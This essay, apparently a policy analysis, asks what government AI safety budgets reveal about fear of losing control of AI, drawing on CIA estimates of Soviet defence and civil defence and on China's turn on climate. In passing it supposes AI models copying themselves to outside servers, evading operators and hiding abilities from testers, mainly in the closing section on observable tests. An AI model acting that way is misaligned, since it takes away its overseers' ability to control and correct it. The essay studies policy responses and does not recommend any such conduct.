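Another possibility is that funding lags behind a recent change of view. In a July 2026 speech, Xi called for measures to forestall loss of control, and in September the internet regulator recognised the risk in its new governance framework. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* also reported in August that the risk indices on its monitoring platform had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. NSFC's regular grants respond slowly to such events. NSFC published its guide for explainable AI in January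 2025, about 18 months before Xi's speech, for projects that began in January 2026, and most of the money will last until the end of 2029.

Late adjustment is a weaker explanation for the years before 2026. Chinese leaders called for an AI safety supervision system in July 2024 and warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" at a Politburo study session on AI in April 2025. Neither statement specified loss of control. The 2025 grant guide appeared before the second statement, but the leadership had time to start a special programme if it considered the matter urgent.

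NSFC can act quickly. It accepted applications for its generative AI programme in January 2024 and set 1 March as the starting date. A call in early 2027 for research on overseeing or shutting down advanced systems would be much better evidence of concern than another general call for research on *anquan* (safety or security), especially if it offered more than 3 million yuan.

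## Other reasons for high or low figures

Most safety work is useful to people who have no fear of losing control of AI. Even a Chinese grant call for research on shutting down advanced AI systems could have an ordinary commercial purpose, because a company that sells AI agents needs to be able to stop them. A government that does fear losing control can also respond in ways that cost very little.

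### Spending without fear

A government may pay for safety research because it wants products that work. Doctors have good reason to distrust a diagnostic system they cannot check, so a state that wants AI in its hospitals has to solve that problem. This motive may explain much of the Chinese science foundation's programme on explainable AI.

Spending on cybersecurity is harder to separate from spending on loss of control because some measures serve both purposes. A locked-down server protects a model's weights from thieves and makes it harder for the model to copy itself elsewhere. Some of the tools funded by Britain's October 2026 security package may therefore help contain a disobedient system, even though ministers were mainly worried about misuse.

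Countries can also gain influence over standards through safety work. If a country's tests become the international norm, its companies avoid the cost of adapting to another country's tests. CAISI's official tasks include ensuring American dominance of international standards, and China has similar ambitions. The China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, finds that Beijing sees promoting its AI technology and rules abroad as a way to achieve diplomatic and geopolitical goals. Xi presented China's Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 at a gathering for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas investment and infrastructure programme. The venue suggests that he was addressing countries China wanted as partners.

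Prestige is difficult to document as a motive for spending, since no budget lists it as a purpose. Britain plausibly hosted the first AI safety summit for prestige, but this has not been proven.

There is better evidence that some Chinese AI safety activity is display for foreign observers. Singer and colleagues noticed that CnAISDA's website is only in English, which is odd for a body whose members are all Chinese. A safety pledge by Chinese AI developers is a less clear case, because it came out in both Chinese and English. Singer took the pledge as a sign that leading developers in China and the West agree on the need for safeguards against catastrophic risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) supports dialogue on those risks but warns that the search for common ground can hide how differently China views AI and its strategic importance.

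A government can have several of these motives and also fear losing control of AI. Its spending is better evidence of that fear if it includes work that the other motives would not lead it to fund.

### Fear without spending

Published research is a public good because one country can use it without leaving less for others. A government may therefore let others pay for it. The table applies the earlier spending model to two countries, assuming that $1 billion of research removes almost a tenth of the remaining risk. Country B thinks a catastrophe is more likely than Country A does, but B is smaller and has less to lose.

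| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Believed probability of catastrophe | 1% | 1.5% |
| Loss to the country | $100 trillion | $50 trillion |
| Best spending if it cannot use the other's research | $46 billion | $43 billion |
| Best spending if it can use half of it | $33 billion | $27 billion |
| Best spending if it can use all of it | $46 billion | zero |

When all research is public, A's $46 billion reduces the risk below the point at which B, acting alone, would have stopped spending. Another dollar from B would reduce B's expected loss by only 75 cents, so B spends nothing, even though it considers a catastrophe more likely than A does. That dollar would also reduce A's expected loss by a dollar, but B has no reason to count A's savings. Together the two countries ought to spend about $52 billion.

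Free riding should leave some traces. B still needs people who can understand A's papers and apply them to its own systems, so a free rider that feared losing control would probably employ a small group of specialists and send them to foreign conferences. But a government that only wants to follow a competitor's research would do much the same.

Money from companies and charities can also keep government spending low. An American official who worries about losing control of AI may decide that public money would add little because AI companies and Open Philanthropy already pay for a good deal of research. This explanation works less well for China, where private donors for safety research seem to be scarce. It also depends on officials trusting the companies' research, which is less likely if they fear what those companies are building.

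Secret programmes could make any public total too low. A government that fears losing control of AI has a reason to keep its research secret, because a test that shows how a model might escape also helps someone who wants it to escape. But secret spending could exist alongside a public budget of any size, so an analyst needs some independent sign that a programme exists.

A government may fear a danger and still spend little on a remedy it doubts, as American civil defence shows. In 1977 the United States was spending less than $100 million a year on protecting its population from nuclear attack. The National Security Council's *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense* (1977) estimates that copying the Soviet programme in America would have cost about $2 billion a year, more than 20 times as much. The US government was plainly worried about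 nuclear war, but it relied on deterrence and arms talks to prevent one. Its spending on shelters therefore left out nearly everything it was doing about the danger.

A government can also fear its rival more than its own AI. Sheehan found in 2024 that safety had become a higher priority for Beijing but remained linked to geopolitical competition and technological advancement. Officials in that position may respond to their fear by buying more computing power, reasoning that whoever builds the most advanced systems will at least be able to decide how to control them. Their safety budget would then look small beside their spending on capabilities.

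Governments can also regulate instead of funding research. A state could require every AI data centre to have a tested shutdown procedure and pay only for a few inspectors. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026), a New York Times report, suggests that Beijing's answer to a rogue AI could be to "pull the plug", black out the internet and round up the people responsible. Officials who are sure this would work have little reason to fear losing control or to fund research, but officials with doubts might still prefer it to a research programme that could take ten years. To tell the two groups apart, an analyst would have to find out whether anyone has practised the shutdown and whether the plan covers copies of the AI on servers abroad.

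### The doubled estimate of Soviet defence spending

During the Cold War, American analysts spent decades trying to infer Soviet leaders' beliefs from Soviet spending. Some Soviet officials later described what the leadership had thought, which makes it possible to check the method.

In May 1976 George Bush, then director of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), told Congress that Soviet defence had cost 50 to 55 billion roubles in 1975, about twice the agency's previous estimate. *The CIA's Goof in Assessing the Soviets* (1977), an article in Business Week, breaks down the change.

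| Soviet defence in 1975 | Old estimate, billion roubles | New estimate, billion roubles |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and military construction | 5.5 | 21.0 |
| Maintenance and operations | 4.3 | 11.0 |
| Pay, food and personal equipment | 8.5 | 10.5 |
| Research, development and testing | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| Total | 27.5 | 52.5 |

Because the CIA could not get these amounts from Soviet accounts, it estimated what each weapon would cost in dollars for an American manufacturer to make. It then converted the dollars into roubles, often with ratios based on the prices of similar civilian goods, some of which dated from 1955. With this method, the agency's cost estimates could be badly wrong even if it had counted every tank correctly.

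According to the CIA, this was more or less what had happened. It found that Soviet arms factories were only about half as efficient as it had assumed, so the same weapons cost the country twice as much as it had estimated. Critics pointed out that this would only double the estimate for weapons, which had nearly quadrupled. They suspected that the agency had also underestimated the number or quality of the weapons. For example, it learned what equipment some Soviet armoured vehicles carried only when Israel captured them in 1973. Higher prices probably explain much of the error, but it isn't clear that they explain all of it.

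The decisive evidence for the new total came from classified Soviet documents that two American intelligence analysts obtained covertly. One analyst said that economic analysis alone would probably never have revealed the mistake.

The revision changed what the figures seemed to show about Soviet priorities. Under the old estimates, defence spending had fallen from about 12% of national income in the mid-1950s to about 6% in the mid-1970s, which suggested that Soviet leaders were becoming less worried or less ambitious. The new estimate for 1970 to 1975 was 11% to 13%, although Soviet leaders had not changed their behaviour between the two estimates.

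American generals cared more about the size of the Soviet forces than their cost in roubles. The CIA's *The Economic Impact of Soviet Military Spending* puts the Soviet effort in 1974 at about $93 billion in American prices, 20% more than the United States spent. Working out what Soviet leaders gave up requires the rouble cost, which is much harder to estimate. Even that is not enough, because leaders act on what they think a programme costs. The CIA called Soviet perceptions of the burden "elusive". Politburo members seldom discussed it, and when they did, they said defence was a burden but the country would meet its military needs.

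The estimate of Chinese AI safety spending has the same weakness, since a better guess at the cost of a paper could multiply the total even if officials were no more worried.

A rise in spending as a share of national income could also mislead analysts. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Arms Growth Slows* reports that by 1986, American agencies believed defence had grown from 12–14% of Soviet national income in the early 1970s to 15–17% in the early 1980s. They also believed that growth in military spending had slowed since 1974. The share could still rise because the economy was growing even more slowly than military spending. Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, suggested that Soviet leaders in the mid-1970s may have come to see the external threat as manageable. If he was right, defence took a growing share of income even though Soviet leaders had become less afraid.

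Part of Soviet arms spending had little to do with any threat. BDM, a Pentagon contractor, interviewed former Soviet officers and weapons designers around the time of the Soviet collapse and completed a study in 1995. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports their accounts that the arms industry had enough political power to deliver more weapons than the armed forces requested, including some they did not want. When some officials proposed fewer missiles, according to these accounts, the industry objected that workers would lose their jobs. BDM concluded that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness because they assumed that the military had planned the whole build-up.

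Fear still played a large part. Almost everyone BDM interviewed had believed that the United States was preparing for a first strike, and the Soviet Union sought more missiles partly because it feared falling behind. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had commissioned the study, was not entirely persuaded that the arms industry had been so important. Fear and the arms industry's influence can each lead to a large budget, so the budget's size doesn't show how much each contributed.

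### Shelters and the belief in survival

Soviet civil defence is a closer parallel to AI safety, because it was a programme to limit the harm from a catastrophe. In the 1970s American analysts argued over whether it showed that Soviet leaders thought they could survive a nuclear war. The historian Richard Pipes believed that Soviet leaders thought the better-prepared country could win such a war and remain a viable society. A large shelter programme seemed to fit this view.

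Analysts first had to agree on the size of the Soviet civil defence programme. In an October 1977 memo, Samuel Huntington, a political scientist on the National Security Council staff, reported the findings of a joint study by American agencies. The study found that the programme cost about 400 million roubles a year and had 117,000 full-time workers, and that its shelters had room for about 110,000 leaders and at least 10% to 20% of city dwellers.

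Other estimates of Soviet civil defense were far apart. The CIA's *Comparison of US and USSR Civil Defense Programs* puts the cost at more than 150 million roubles a year but less than two or three times that amount. *Shelters in Soviet war survival strategy*, a University of Miami report based on published Soviet material and human sources, puts shelter construction alone at 2 billion roubles and finds shelter space for 50% to 60% of people in likely target cities. The CIA later estimated, in the mid-1980s, that there was shelter for only 11.2% of the urban population.

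Huntington expected both "alarmists" and "relaxers" to find support in the joint study. An American attack with 2,200 weapons on economic targets would kill an estimated 5 to 10 million Soviet citizens if there were a week to evacuate the cities, and 50 to 70 million if there were less than two hours' warning. An alarmist could conclude from the lower range that Soviet leaders might risk a war. But the agencies also found that civil defence could not prevent the Soviet economy from breaking down. They judged that Soviet leaders could not be confident in civil defence and that it would not make them more willing to risk an attack. The State Department took an even more relaxed view.

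*The Effects of Nuclear War* lists further weaknesses in the programme, including public apathy and bureaucratic problems. Industry had little protection and was hardly dispersed. A government that expected to fight and recover would have had good reason to correct this.

The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986) estimates that four parts of the programme cost 470 million roubles, less than 1% of the Soviet defence budget. It estimates that copying them in the United States would have cost $4.5 billion, more than twice Huntington's figure, although the rouble amount was only 18% higher. The two estimates cover somewhat different activities, but American inflation and wages probably explain much of the gap, since about 77% of the dollar cost was for personnel.

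The 1986 memorandum argues that Soviet leaders took civil defence seriously, citing as part of the evidence that they kept investing in it when budgets were tight. The State Department again dissented because it saw no sign that the leaders expected the programme to add more than marginally to Soviet strength or to produce a satisfactory outcome in a war.

Later testimony mostly supports the relaxed view. According to Burr and Savranskaya, a Defence Ministry study in 1968 found that the Soviet Union could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. In a 1972 exercise, Soviet leaders heard that an American attack would kill 80 million citizens and destroy 85% of industry. A general who was there recalled that Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, trembled when told to press a button and asked whether it was "definitely an exercise". In 1981 the General Staff concluded that using nuclear weapons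 would be catastrophic.

The interviews do not all support Burr and Savranskaya's statement that nobody in the leadership believed the official line that the country could survive. General Andrian Danilevich, a key witness, said that survival had been accepted as possible until the early 1980s, and that planners had adjusted their models to make the results look better. The interviewees were also speaking years later, and some may have preferred to remember themselves as cautious.

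The testimony still suggests that the alarmists drew the wrong conclusion from the shelters. Soviet leaders were afraid of nuclear war and built shelters first for themselves and essential workers. They could do this without believing that the country would survive. In a chapter on American civil defence in *United States Civil Defense*, the Soviet general Tolstikov (1964) claims that civil defence is stronger when citizens are politically united, so drills and lectures may also have served as political education.

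Like the shelters, a large AI safety budget is ambiguous evidence. It might mean only that leaders expect research to solve the problem and intend to keep building more powerful systems.

### How China came to take climate change seriously

The Soviet cases show that analysts can misread a belief that stays much the same, but a government's beliefs can also change, as China's did on climate. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese leaders now genuinely believe climate change is a serious danger, and that the turning point came in the late 2000s. Chan, who writes about Chinese industrial policy, offers the case as a lesson for people who want China to take AI risks more seriously.

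China was a founding member of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, but for years it resisted binding commitments, mainly because it was worried about electricity supply. In the 1980s and 1990s, peak demand often exceeded supply by 10% to 20%, and parts of the country had rolling blackouts. Some Chinese commentators described climate policy as a Western conspiracy to slow the country's development, though this was far from the mainstream view.

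In the 2000s, twelve government agencies spent four years studying how climate change would affect China. Their report, published in 2006, found that climate change was already threatening the country's ecosystems and food security. Chan regards this as a major turning point. Yet the following year, President Hu Jintao still argued that developed countries should cut emissions first and help poorer ones, for which economic development was the priority. Much like Country B, China had officially assessed the danger but wanted others to act first. In 2011, clean technology became a core part of the national five-year plan, and public climate denial faded, possibly partly because of censorship.

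A small amount of research spending therefore came before the change of belief, and the large investments came with it or after it. Using clean-energy investment to date the change would probably have put it several years too late. An analyst who noticed that twelve agencies were studying the subject might have seen the change coming, even though that work must have cost very little compared with the later investments.

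The large investments are also difficult to interpret because China had another reason to make them. It is the world's largest importer of oil and gas, and solar panels and electric cars reduce its dependence on imports. Chan addresses this by looking at coal, which China has plenty of. A government that cared only about energy security would have no reason to work so hard to move away from coal, or to cut emissions from steel, aluminium and cement. This is a good test, but cleaner air in Chinese cities is another reason to burn less coal.

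Ding and Seligsohn (2026), in *An Accidental Climate Revolution*, are more sceptical of a climate mission. They describe China as transforming the world by mundane means, without taking on the role of climate leader. If they are right, much of the spending that Chan associates with conviction would have happened without it.

Chan thinks Chinese policymakers will take large-scale AI risks seriously once they see them as a domestic problem instead of a foreign demand. On this view, an early sign would be an official study by several ministries of how runaway AI could harm China. The closest so far may be CAICT's November 2025 report, but that came from a single ministry's think tank. The delay between belief and spending could also be longer for AI than it was for climate. Solar panels and batteries became profitable exports, so ministries and companies had their own reasons to support them.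 Research on overseeing dangerous AI systems has no comparable market.

### Observations that could separate the explanations

Chan's coal test works because energy security and concern about the climate lead to different decisions about coal. Similar tests are possible for AI.

| Observation | If the government fears losing control | If it has other motives | Available data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make-up of safety spending | Money for oversight, containment and tests for deception | Money for reliable products, cyber defence, content rules or standards | Partly public in Britain, scarce in China |
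| Survival through budget cuts | Work on loss of control shrinks less than other research | The best-connected programmes survive | Several years of itemised budgets, which few countries publish |
| Reaction to incidents | New work after an AI system evades its operators, even abroad | New work after hacks, before summits or after product failures | Dates are mostly public, earlier plans often are not |
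| Classified hiring | Secret agencies recruit specialists in alignment and oversight | They recruit mainly for cyber and weapons work | Only fragments, such as job advertisements |
| Accepted delays to capability | The state holds back systems that it wants itself | It delays nothing, or only systems that others could misuse | Company releases are public, state projects usually secret |

What a government funds is the easiest thing to study, and a few grants could be enough to distinguish between motives. A government that wants reliable chatbots has little reason to pay for research on models that hide their abilities from testers. It is harder to rule out spending for show or to influence standards, because once other governments discuss deception in AI, even an unworried one may want an expert who can take part. If spending is low because a government relies on foreign research, the little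 it does spend should go to people who can apply that research, while a government that relies on regulation should have inspectors and shutdown rules.

In 1986 the CIA used programmes' survival through budget cuts as evidence, but the later interviews show why this can mislead. Soviet weapons programmes continued partly because ministries wanted to keep their factories busy. An AI safety institute with many employees and supporters in parliament could survive for similar reasons. A cut to the institute's total budget would be more informative if the officials overseeing it specifically protected its work on loss of control. Officials who mainly wanted prestige would more likely protect summits and international partnerships.

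After an incident, how a government responds is better evidence of what it fears than how much it spends. Suppose an AI agent at a foreign company copies itself to outside servers without any human attacker. A government concerned with cyberattacks might patch its networks, while one that fears losing control would also want to know whether its own laboratories could stop such an agent. The timing of the response is also evidence, because a government that mainly wants to be seen acting would tend to save its announcement for the next summit.

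The absence of a reaction is weaker evidence than a reaction. In 1986 the CIA found no new Soviet civil defence measures in response to the worsening of relations with the United States since 1980. This could have meant that Soviet leaders were less worried than their speeches suggested, or that they expected no benefit from more shelters. The agency added that its reporting was limited, so it might have missed new measures.

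Evidence of classified hiring would help test the claim that a frightened government is spending in secret. Agencies can hide a budget more easily than the disappearance of well-known researchers from conferences and journals. A secret programme would be more plausible if several specialists in AI oversight moved to state laboratories and stopped publishing, though the state might want them to build better weapons. Researchers who stop publishing may also have joined a company that keeps its work confidential. Job advertisements that require both a security clearance and experience with deceptive models would be more specific evidence. Outsiders can collect these for Britain and the United States, but much less easily for China.

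For governments that spend little, the best test of whether they fear losing control is whether they accept delays, because a state that doubts the value of research or relies on foreign papers can still postpone a dangerous system. A state that spends little because it fears falling behind would be expected to avoid delays. Delays can also have other motives. Washington delayed the release of GPT-5.6 in 2026, but the publicly known testing at the time was about cyberattacks, so the decision does not show that officials expected the model to escape. A delay would be stronger evidence if it applied to a model that the government planned to use only on its own closed networks, where outsiders could not misuse it.

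The Soviet Union may have made a sacrifice of this kind. Its engineers worked on Dead Hand, a system that could have launched nuclear missiles automatically if sensors detected an attack and the leadership was dead. Danilevich told BDM that the Soviet side had explored the idea and stopped because it considered such systems too dangerous and unreliable. If so, the military gave up a weapon it had a strong reason to want, because it did not trust a machine with the decision. Several other interviewees said the automatic trigger was deployed, to be activated only in a crisis. American analysts at the time could not have used the decision as evidence either way, and the witnesses still disagreed about it after the Soviet Union collapsed.
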